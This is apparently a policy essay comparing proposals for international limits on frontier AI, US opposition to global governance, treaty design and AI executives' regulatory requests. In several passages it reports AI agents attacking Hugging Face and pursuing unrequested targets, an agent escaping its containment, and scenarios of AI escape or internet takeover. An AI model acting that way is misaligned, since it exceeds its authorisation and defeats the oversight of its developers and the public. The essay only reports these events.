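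Davidson would avoid the problem by stopping countries from building data centres while letting algorithms improve. If the deal failed, countries would need time to build more data centres. Kokotajlo calls this reasonable but prefers his own version, because an algorithm, unlike a chip, cannot be destroyed once people know it. Safer training methods might also need ten times as much compute.

Friedman's most serious objection is that both countries may fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should be ahead. A deal that gave China access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing, but Washington might refuse it for the same reason. Beijing would see terms that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Kokotajlo answers that the terms are negotiable. In the scenario, the United States gives up its lead in algorithms but keeps its lead in compute, and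 he suspects that Chinese intelligence already obtains most of the algorithms.

Friedman also doubts that either state could do its part. An American president would have to reorganise a private industry within a few years, despite Congress and the courts, and a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent. China would have to open sensitive research to outsiders. Friedman thinks Plan A assumes each country has the other's strengths. Kokotajlo pictures something less formal than a treaty, closer to the daily contact between American and Soviet officials during the Second World War. That might avoid a ratification vote, but the next president could abandon the deal more easily.

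### Where the two proposals part

Both plans start with locating the chips, but MIRI would forbid research that Plan A would publish. Scher and colleagues worry that a more efficient method would let people train dangerous models on hardware nobody monitors. Kokotajlo worries more about a company or government secretly deciding what values the most powerful systems have. Plan A would also restrict dangerous lines of research, but through national regulators, who would have to recognise each one and agree to stop it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post doubted that agencies could keep up, and imagined an overworked American office taking months to react to a subtle advance in India while other companies copied it. That worry seems fair, and MIRI's blanket ban is simpler to apply, though not to verify.

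The proposals differ in duration mostly because the two groups disagree about how long an agreement could survive. Plan A aims for about eleven years because it expects deals to decay and secret projects to catch up. MIRI prepares for decades because alignment may be very hard and a short pause might not be enough. Kokotajlo says he might switch to supporting a full shutdown if he became convinced that governments could keep a deal stable for decades.

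Another commenter suggested making a long halt less fragile by dismantling the factories and machines that produce advanced chips. Rebuilding them would take an estimated ten to twenty years, so if the halt broke down, there would be time to negotiate again. A member of the project thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, although a hidden stock of chips would then give its owner a greater advantage. Scher and colleagues considered a similar measure but rejected it, partly to keep existing AI in use and partly because winning political support for it would be harder.

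MIRI's staged path lets governments move gradually but sets no dates, so it could easily be too slow. Plan A needs an abrupt political change of course in 2029. Kokotajlo's own median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, before the deal begins.

Partly for this reason, he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. For example, the government could require companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and 20 percent for research and training, which he guesses would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. He expects China to slow down as well, because its developers copy so much from American ones. This is compatible with MIRI's estimate that China would soon catch up with a paused United States, because Chinese developers could close a six-month gap by copying but would then have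 nobody left to copy.

Kokotajlo's group has also run about a hundred war games on the arrival of advanced AI. In a minority of them, the players leading the United States and China suddenly agreed to shut down their data centres, often after an AI had escaped. In most of these cases, they agreed too late. The games are weak evidence of what real leaders would do, but they suggest that political will could appear within days.

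## The case against a global AI regime

The MIRI draft and Plan A both need an American president who wants a deal with China. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). His government objects to global rules on principle. Other critics think a treaty would backfire, and some people who badly want one doubt it could be ready in time.

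### The American refusal

Trump told the Assembly that AI would be "bigger than the industrial revolution" and that he would not stifle its growth. He said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports his view that whoever masters the technology first wins. He also compared warnings about AI with predictions that global warming would kill everyone within twelve years. Borenstein points out that the 2018 UN report Trump was alluding to made no such prediction.

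Trump said "we have to be careful" with AI and promised that the Department of Justice would watch it closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). So he accepts some oversight, as long as Americans do it.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took the same position at the Security Council the next day. ABC News quoted him as saying that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to set up new global governance, and that the United States wanted its allies and partners to "share in the benefits of this technology". He did not object to governments talking, as long as the talks did not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

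This policy predates the incidents of July 2026. Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the Security Council in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In New Delhi the following February, he said AI could not bring a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralized control", the news site Common Dreams reported.

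Opponents of a global AI regime have a reasonable case. If AI speeds up medical progress and economic growth, a treaty that slows AI would delay those benefits. American voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly, but not a global regulator. A global body would also give a say to rival countries and to countries with no AI industry to lose.

Some in the industry agree with Trump. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him, but Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the fears overblown, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. Nvidia sells the chips that a limit on compute would restrict, so Huang has a commercial interest in opposing one, though critics say the executives who ask for rules have commercial interests too. His opposition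 matters because the MIRI draft and Plan A both rely on tracking chips, which would be harder without Nvidia's help.

The main weakness in the American position is the idea that the first country to master AI wins. That is plausible if the winner can control what it has built. Otherwise, it may be the first to lose control, and others would suffer too. The Department of Justice can supervise American companies, but not a Chinese developer whose system escapes.

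The administration has also been willing to restrict AI. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. That order is hard to reconcile with the promise to share AI's benefits with allies, because it covers their citizens too. It suggests that the administration objects much less to controls on AI than to anyone else imposing them. It might therefore accept a deal with Beijing that American agencies enforced at home, even though it would reject a UN regulator.

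*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the administration and its allies as "lonely" in opposing ground rules set by governments. More than twenty mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures just before the Assembly met. But China did not support that appeal either, and the other countries cannot outvote a government that has jurisdiction over most frontier developers. They can try to persuade it or wait for the next administration. Trump's term runs until January 2029, slightly past Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research.

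Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, complained to Borenstein that Trump and Guterres both push people to pick a side. He thought the interesting debate was about which mechanisms would keep powerful systems under control. Some critics doubt that a treaty would be one of those mechanisms.

### How a treaty could do harm

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, a Lawfare article, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that a badly designed agreement could undermine the peace and security it was meant to protect. They worry that governments would set rules before anyone agreed on what the rules should achieve. They cite research showing that people within a single country disagree about what a well-aligned model would be like, and expect countries with different political values to disagree more. They also fear that limits on what AI can do would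 become limits on what people can say and learn, and that other countries would press the United States to weaken its constitutional protection of free speech.

This is a stronger argument against a treaty that demands "fair" or "safe" AI than against a ceiling on compute, which regulators can apply without a theory of fairness. But governments can also set a ceiling too early. As training methods become more efficient, a ceiling that looks cautious when governments sign the treaty could be far too high by the time the last of them ratifies it.

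McBride and Thierer also think a treaty would restrain only the countries that intended to comply. They argue that states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that authoritarian governments would either refuse to sign or sign and carry on as before. China had recently declined to endorse even a non-binding text on military AI. In their view, if the United States limited its own industry, other countries would use the time to catch up or overtake it.

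McBride and Thierer do not think inspections would solve this. Nuclear inspectors have a clear task, and they can look for components that are rare, expensive or too bulky to move easily. AI inspectors would probably need deep access to models, data and private code. McBride and Thierer think governments are highly unlikely to allow that access, given the commercial and military value of what the inspectors would see.

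Much of this harm is avoidable. A treaty that both countries had to ratify would never take effect if China refused to sign, so the United States would give up nothing. If China signed and was caught cheating, the United States could leave. The serious danger is undetected cheating, because the honest side would keep holding back without knowing it was losing. The argument therefore depends heavily on how good verification can be.

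Their alternative, staying ahead of rivals, looks weaker now than it did in January 2025. They relied on research that found AI unlikely to create new weapons threats, and said little about systems escaping their developers' control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were American, so a larger American lead would not have protected anyone from them.

A treaty could also put too much power in one place. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that the single global project in Scher and colleagues' plan could become powerful compared with any one member state. Everyone else would still be under the old restrictions, so whoever controlled the project would have no competitor. Many governments might reasonably refuse to create such a project.

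But having no regime carries a similar risk. According to Xinhua, Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that concentration of power was one of three major threats requiring international cooperation. The winner of an unregulated race would probably answer to fewer people than a global project would. Plan A would keep several developers in business to avoid both outcomes.

### Time limits, reviews and withdrawal

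Governments can protect themselves against bad rules by deciding in advance how the rules will end. The default in international law is strict. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if a treaty has no clause about ending or leaving it, a state normally needs the consent of all the others to get out. It can leave alone only if the parties meant to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it, or in a few narrow cases such as a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Negotiators therefore usually add one or more of these clauses:

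- A time limit ends the treaty on a set date unless the parties extend it.
- A review date obliges the parties to meet and reconsider the rules, which normally stay in force if they cannot agree on changes.
- A withdrawal clause lets one party leave after a period of notice.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 to cut their long-range nuclear forces, was to last fifteen years, after which the parties could agree to a five-year extension. Either side could withdraw earlier, on six months' notice, if "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. The Soviet Union collapsed before the fifteen years were up, and the United States and Russia negotiated replacements.

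Finke adapts this design to AI. The proposal assumes that China and the members of NATO, the Western military alliance, have agreed on a compute limit much like MIRI's. The agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for raising the limit. If the members could not agree on those conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. A member could withdraw after an extraordinary event, on four months' notice.

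Finke chose a four-month notice period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips and started building, members could give notice at once and be free to respond by the time it finished. In a study of 86 international agreements, nearly three-quarters had a longer notice period.

This design answers much of the worry about premature rules. Before signing, governments would need to agree only on a temporary limit and a deadline for deciding what should replace it, not on a definition of safe AI. They also protected the ozone layer in stages, but in a different order. The 1985 Vienna Convention committed states to research and left binding cuts for later. Finke would start with the restrictions, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did, and decide later on the conditions for lifting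 them.

But a government that wanted the limits gone could refuse every proposed condition until the five years ran out. Finke suggests that an agreed subset of members could decide instead, though the states left out might then be less willing to join. There is also no tested model to copy, because none of the treaties Finke reviewed, on subjects from warships to greenhouse gases, sets conditions for deciding that it has done its job and can end.

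Time limits also give companies a date to prepare for. A developer that expected the agreement to lapse could prepare for a burst of training the day after, and lobby against renewal in the meantime. Withdrawal clauses also cause disputes. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and many members still do not accept that it has left. Some states stop participating without invoking the clause. Russia suspended its participation in New START, a successor to START, while the treaty was still in force.

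An agreement that is easy to leave is harder to rely on. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could realistically build frontier AI.

Exit clauses are much less help against cheating. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If the United States discovered a violation and then waited four months to serve out its notice, it could lose more than half of that lead, on top of whatever it had lost before the discovery. An exit clause doesn't help at all if a government never discovers the violation. A right to leave also wouldn't do much about an over-powerful global project, because a country that left would have to start again from far behind.

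### Wanted, but too late

Some people accept that a regime would be good and still think it cannot arrive in time. Goldstein, writing in June 2026 for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, sets out the reasons for thinking so. He was responding to a report by Anthropic on AI that builds its own successors, which he takes to be perhaps two years away. Anthropic had said that slowing down would probably be good if it could be done, and had been frank about the difficulties. Goldstein draws four from its report:

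- Earlier arms control regimes took decades to build, because states needed both the equipment for checking and enough trust to use it.
- A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and anyone who secretly carried on while others stopped could take the lead.
- Monitoring would have to cover frontier developers everywhere.
- Chip designers and manufacturers would have to take part, in a market where total AI computing capacity has been growing by more than 300 percent a year.

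Goldstein adds a fifth, China, which he says Anthropic's analysis never mentions. He thinks Beijing is unlikely to cooperate and that a global pause is impossible without China. Outdated procedures would also handicap a UN process. The Stimson Center notes that many of them date from "an era of telegrams".

Goldstein still wants governments and companies to try, since the alternative is to wait and see what happens. Anyone who concludes that a treaty is not worth pursuing has to go further than he does, and needs all of these premises:

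1. AI could escape human control within a few years.
2. A regime able to prevent this would take longer than that to start working.
3. Nothing quicker would reduce the danger enough to be worth the effort.
4. A regime that came late would be of little use.

Three separate reasons support the second premise: treaties have historically been slow, the United States and China are reluctant, and compliance is difficult to check. Any one of these could be enough to make a regime late, so evidence that treaties can sometimes be quick would not refute the premise. The fourth premise is already doubtful, because even a late regime could prevent some misuse.

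The first premise is also less certain than Goldstein suggests. He predicts that self-improving AI will cut the time between advances from months to "literally seconds", but he gives no evidence, and developers still need time and physical chips to train a new model. If he were right, no institution run by people could keep up, with or without a treaty. The argument about timing does not depend on this prediction, because even a deadline of two or three years would be hard to meet, and harder if one of the two necessary governments spent most of that time refusing to negotiate.

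## What AI executives have asked for and the reasons they give

The heads of the leading AI companies disagree with Trump more about how dangerous AI is than about who should make the rules. Most have asked for American law or a coalition led by the United States. Very little of what they propose would require a treaty, and the proposal that most clearly requires one is more than three years old.

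### An atomic energy agency for AI

In May 2023, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. The AI agency would cover every project above a threshold of capability or compute, and could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment.

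Those rules would have been binding. Inspectors cannot enter a country's data centres without its government's consent, so the agency would have needed a treaty or something close to one. But the three founders were planning for future systems and suggested that companies could start with voluntary measures.

### A coalition led by Washington

On 17 June 2026, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attended a private lunch in Évian-les-Bains, France, with the leaders of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies. Most of what is known about the lunch comes from unnamed sources and an OpenAI briefing. According to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), the executives wanted a US-led coalition that would set rules for AI and exclude China. Amodei proposed cooperation on access to frontier models, on the chip trade, and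 against cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Altman asked for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing" and give impartial analysis of risks.

Days earlier, the American government had made Anthropic cut off foreign access to its newest models, so the executives were asking allies to follow a government that had just shown it could deny them the technology.

Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the same month, described such a coalition in more detail. Democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules and defend each other against hostile uses of AI. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the legal force of the safety rules would depend on the laws each member passed. Amodei hoped membership would become attractive enough for the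 whole world to join eventually.

Over five weeks in June and July, the three executives also each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* matches each plan to an existing regulator:

- Amodei's model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. A federal agency could block the release of a dangerous model from its first day.
- Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. The industry would pay for a standards body whose reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become a condition of selling a model.
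- Altman's model is again the International Atomic Energy Agency. A forum led by the United States would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to frontier models and markets to secure compliance.

Amodei's plan is the most binding. It would require independent testing of models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Anthropic had previously focused on laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, but Amodei now considered disclosure insufficient. He added that even stricter rules might be needed if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

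Altman kept the nuclear comparison from 2023 but changed how the body would get its power. The earlier agency would have relied on inspectors whom governments had agreed to admit, while the 2026 forum would rely on other countries wanting to use American models. A country that refused the forum's standards would break no law but could lose access to those models. This avoids the wait for ratification but gives the forum little leverage over China, which has strong models of its own.

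The three plans caused little division in the industry. Altman called Hassabis's proposal "thoughtful" and Elon Musk called it "a good starting point", according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, but the praise committed neither of them to anything.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

The next request came from employees of AI companies. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July, they asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts 1,134 signatories. They asked for the means to slow down, which a government could provide without restricting any company.

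Amodei took up the letter's phrase in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
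3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The second step needs government help because some forms of coordination could be illegal under competition law, which generally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Altman was less worried about this and said OpenAI did not need to wait for new legislation or an exemption before acting on safety.

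Only the third step would create an international regime that included China. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest. Amodei compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side able to deter the other. He argued that a country would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

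### Before the Security Council

On 21 September, in preparation for the Security Council meeting two days later, OpenAI asked the United States to lead work on global technical standards for frontier AI. The standards would also cover recursive self-improvement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026). Ruberry's *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026) described the plan as an American-led coalition.

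Altman told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10 percent or 0.1 percent. He said companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, lists what he wanted from governments:

- shared standards for testing models, judging their risks and keeping people in charge, which would let countries compare results and check on one another
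- rapid reporting of incidents
- secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts

He also said the standards should not protect established companies from newcomers, and should accommodate both developers who publish their models and those who keep them private.

Amodei asked world leaders to agree that AI must not build biological weapons. According to ABC News, he also wanted them to work out how to verify what a model can do, and to set common standards for testing and for dealing with misuse and loss of control. Clément Delangue heads Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. He spoke over a faulty video link, and ABC News attributes specific proposals only to the other two speakers.

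This was the closest the executives came to asking for a UN role. Both Altman and Amodei wanted countries to set safeguards through the Council. But governments could adopt most of what they listed in any forum, and neither list included a UN regulator. Six days later, on 29 September, the leading companies signed an accord at the White House agreeing to police themselves.

### The proposals of 30 November

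By the end of November, Amodei was concentrating on American law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

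Amodei also suggested letting the government block the training of models as well as their release. His June plan had covered only release, so it would not have applied to a model that a company was using internally but had not yet released. He no longer thought voluntary promises were enough: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal the same day, calling for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

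Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be. Constantin points out that they also did not say who would check that companies kept to the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. Unlike most of the others, their proposal would restrict superintelligence itself, but so far it is only an invitation to other companies.

Hassabis supported a global approach that day by endorsing Britain's plan for a non-binding pact, the Manchester Compact.

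### Few of these requests need a treaty

The table sorts the main requests by the kind of agreement or law they would need.

| Route | Who asked for it | How binding |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever in 2023, by implication; Amodei's speed limit agreed with China comes closest since | Binding on states if they ratified it |
| UN role | Altman and Amodei at the Security Council, in general terms | Not specified |
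| US-led coalition | Amodei, Hassabis and Altman at the G7; OpenAI again in September | Depends on members' own laws, backed by access to models, chips and markets |
| Global pact without a treaty | Hassabis, by endorsing the British plan | Soft law |
| American regulation | Amodei in June and November; Hassabis in July | Amodei's version binding at once; Hassabis's voluntary at first |
| Agreement among companies | Altman and Brockman in November | Voluntary |

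The US government could do much of this without the consent of China or the UN. A US law would cover the American companies, which lead the field, and could considerably reduce the danger from their models. But it would not meet the test of a regime that arrives in time, because Chinese developers would have accepted no duties. A law that slowed only American companies would also fail to solve the problem their executives most often cite as their reason for wanting rules.

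### Why they say they cannot slow down alone

Suppose one company spends six months making its next model safer. Its rivals keep going, and some of its customers and researchers may move to them. After six months, the most capable model is about as dangerous as it would have been anyway, but a less careful company now owns it. If all the leading companies slow down together, each keeps its place and the world gains time. But any of them could still get ahead by secretly carrying on, so they also need a way to check on each other.

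Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report of June 2026, applies this argument to a pause. One company could stop immediately, but this "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. Anthropic said that a worthwhile pause would have to meet these conditions:

- Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier take part, in more than one country.
- They all stop under the same conditions.
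- Each can verify that the others have really stopped.
- The agreement specifies what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers did too and there were systems to verify that they had. Nobody can yet provide that kind of verification, but Anthropic promised to help build the systems.

The executives have sometimes said that their companies can slow down despite competition. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI did not believe it was in a race that prevented it from slowing down, and that it had slowed down alone before. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week since their calls for a slower pace.

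They have also slowed some of their own work unilaterally. OpenAI said it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from the environment meant to contain it. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). That is less than a quarter of the minimum wait Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone.

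So a company can slow down alone to some extent. The stated reason makes more sense as a claim that competition limits how long it can do so. The difference between 14 days and 60 days is consistent with that claim.

### Why they want more time, and why China complicates it

Amodei says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so researchers could have learned little about such behaviour by studying them. Current models give researchers plenty to study. In September he estimated that having even an extra year or two to work on alignment before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

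Two developments had convinced Amodei to ask for that time. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also worked together and pursued targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

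Altman and Brockman wrote that a system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", a reason that would remain even if researchers solved alignment. At the Security Council, Altman also said that companies in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions about AI by themselves, and that governments accountable to their people should shape those decisions.

These are reasons for restraint everywhere, but Amodei also wants democracies to stay ahead, because he expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power. In the June essay he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He therefore wants to negotiate with China over safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips. Chinese leaders may see the chip restrictions as a reason to distrust the safety negotiations.

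The same aim helps explain why Amodei is less supportive of a pause than his company's June report. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. A verified pause that included China would address his concern about authoritarian states but would still delay the benefits, so he might oppose a long one even if every country complied.

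Anthropic also doubted that a verified pause could be ready soon. Its report cited the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles as evidence that states can build systems for checking compliance. But such efforts took decades, and the company wrote that "we don't have that long."

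## What AI companies stand to gain from early international rules

An executive can sincerely fear AI and still expect to profit from rules restricting it, so the reasons companies give in public don't establish why they want those rules. A better test is to identify how a particular rule would benefit a company, predict what the company would do if that benefit were its real motive, and check whether it has done so. Much of the evidence comes from American politics, where companies have proposed legal text, but the same incentives would apply to a treaty or a coalition's standards.

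David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has made the accusation of self-interest most forcefully. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (Fortune, 2025). The following August, Fortune (2026) explained his accusation that Anthropic frightens the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, driving start-ups and open-source developers out of business.

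### What regulatory capture means

Sacks is using "regulatory capture" in the classic sense, which goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971 and in which established firms support strict regulation, such as licensing, because it keeps newcomers out. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues use a broader definition that requires both a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers that produced it. On this definition, capture occurs when a company's lobbying makes a good rule useless, but not when a company lobbies for a rule the public needs, even if the rule makes it richer.

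Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts were mostly in the United States and included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. The team did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. Their main worry, shared by a majority, was that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, the opposite of Sacks's concern.

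Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to gain an edge over competitors, and two of them doubted that it mattered. One said AI developers had not yet made their products commercially successful, so they weren't trying to protect a market. The other thought legal barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars.

The study is small and describes the industry at an earlier stage. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic had had two consecutive profitable quarters by September 2026, so the first of those two reasons no longer holds. The study is still a useful warning that capture can take the form of a weak law with a name that makes it sound strong. Wei and colleagues also caution that companies sometimes accuse others of capture to serve their own interests.

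### Equal limits for everyone

If every company has to slow down by the same amount, the leading company keeps its lead and spends less on competing. A company with this motive would ask for common limits while it was ahead and lose interest when it fell behind.

Karpf points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was trying to persuade rivals, but he was also conceding that Anthropic would lose little of its position under the plan.

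OpenAI endorsed the plan within hours, although Karpf describes it as losing to Anthropic at its own game. A company in second place can also gain from a slowdown, because it may catch up while the leader waits, so OpenAI's position doesn't rule out self-interest. Fear explains the support equally well. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, comparing the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Support for equal limits is therefore very weak evidence of motive, and a company's behavior after its rank changes would be better evidence.

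### Costs that small firms feel more

Many compliance costs are fixed. A developer needs evaluators, security staff and lawyers whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

Illustration, with invented figures: suppose a rule costs every developer of a frontier model $20 million a year.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Large | $20 billion | 0.1 percent |
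| Small | $100 million | 20 percent |

The burden on the small firm is 200 times as heavy as on the large one. If the rule exempts firms with revenue below $500 million, the small firm pays nothing, but a firm that has just outgrown the exemption pays 4 percent of its revenue, still forty times the large firm's share. So an exemption protects start-ups but leaves the leading firms with some advantage over a growing challenger.

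In an August reply to Sacks and others, Amodei said the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies below set levels of revenue or training spending and slow only the frontier developers, according to Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026). A company that wanted to crush small rivals would oppose such exemptions, so this is a good answer about start-ups that train their own small models.

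A legal threshold based on computation gives less complete protection to businesses that adapt another company's large model. After the November proposals, Sacks wrote that big labs can absorb fixed costs but that the approach "does not work at all" for the many small custom models companies use, as VandeHei and Allen reported. If the threshold counts the operations used in a model's original training as well as those used to adapt it, a small firm could fall under the rules for a frontier model.

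Open-weight developers, who publish their trained models for anyone to download, also cannot take back the copies if ordered to suspend a model, whereas a company that runs its model on its own servers can obey. Sacks therefore called Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body a "Trojan horse" in Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026), predicting that voluntary standards would become mandatory and disadvantage open models. Hassabis had suggested that voluntary reviews might later become a condition of sale.

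But people can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, which has long worried safety advocates. If open models are more dangerous, rules that weigh more heavily on them may serve the public. Such rules would also help Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but that would not count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition.

### One rulebook in place of many

A company that sells everywhere has to learn each new set of rules and pay to comply with it. In 2025, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold analysed this pressure by modelling AI regulation as a game between governments and companies.

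Within one country, the government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade, and the government either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion. A company that finds the rules too costly may leave. When many countries play at once, the model has four possible results:

- Countries keep their own rules and put up with some evasion.
- Governments harmonise their rules through treaties, mutual recognition or coordinated rulemaking.
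- Companies apply one powerful market's strict rules everywhere, as Apple did when it switched its chargers to USB-C after an EU law.
- Rules diverge so far that companies build separate products or abandon some markets.

Companies tend to favour harmonisation once the differences between countries' rules cost them more than a common standard would. But Lancieri and colleagues think a single global regime is unlikely soon, because governments want to keep control over strategic matters such as compute. They expect rules to be fragmented, with cooperation among countries whose interests align. They also warn that companies could bring about harmonisation by persuading governments everywhere to regulate lightly.

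The model offers reasoned possibilities with examples, but nobody has tested it against data on AI companies' lobbying. It does fit the executives' preference for an American-led coalition over a UN treaty, since a coalition would cover their main markets without requiring China's consent. It also distinguishes companies that want a common rule to reduce paperwork, and would accept a strict one, from companies that want to escape strict rules and would seek a common rule weaker than the ones it replaces.

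### The bill that leaked

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, giving outsiders a rare look at which of these an AI company was asking for. A company spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

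The draft bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and included a revenue test of $500 million. Outside evaluators would have graded the models every 180 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). Labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The first suspension would have lasted 45 days.

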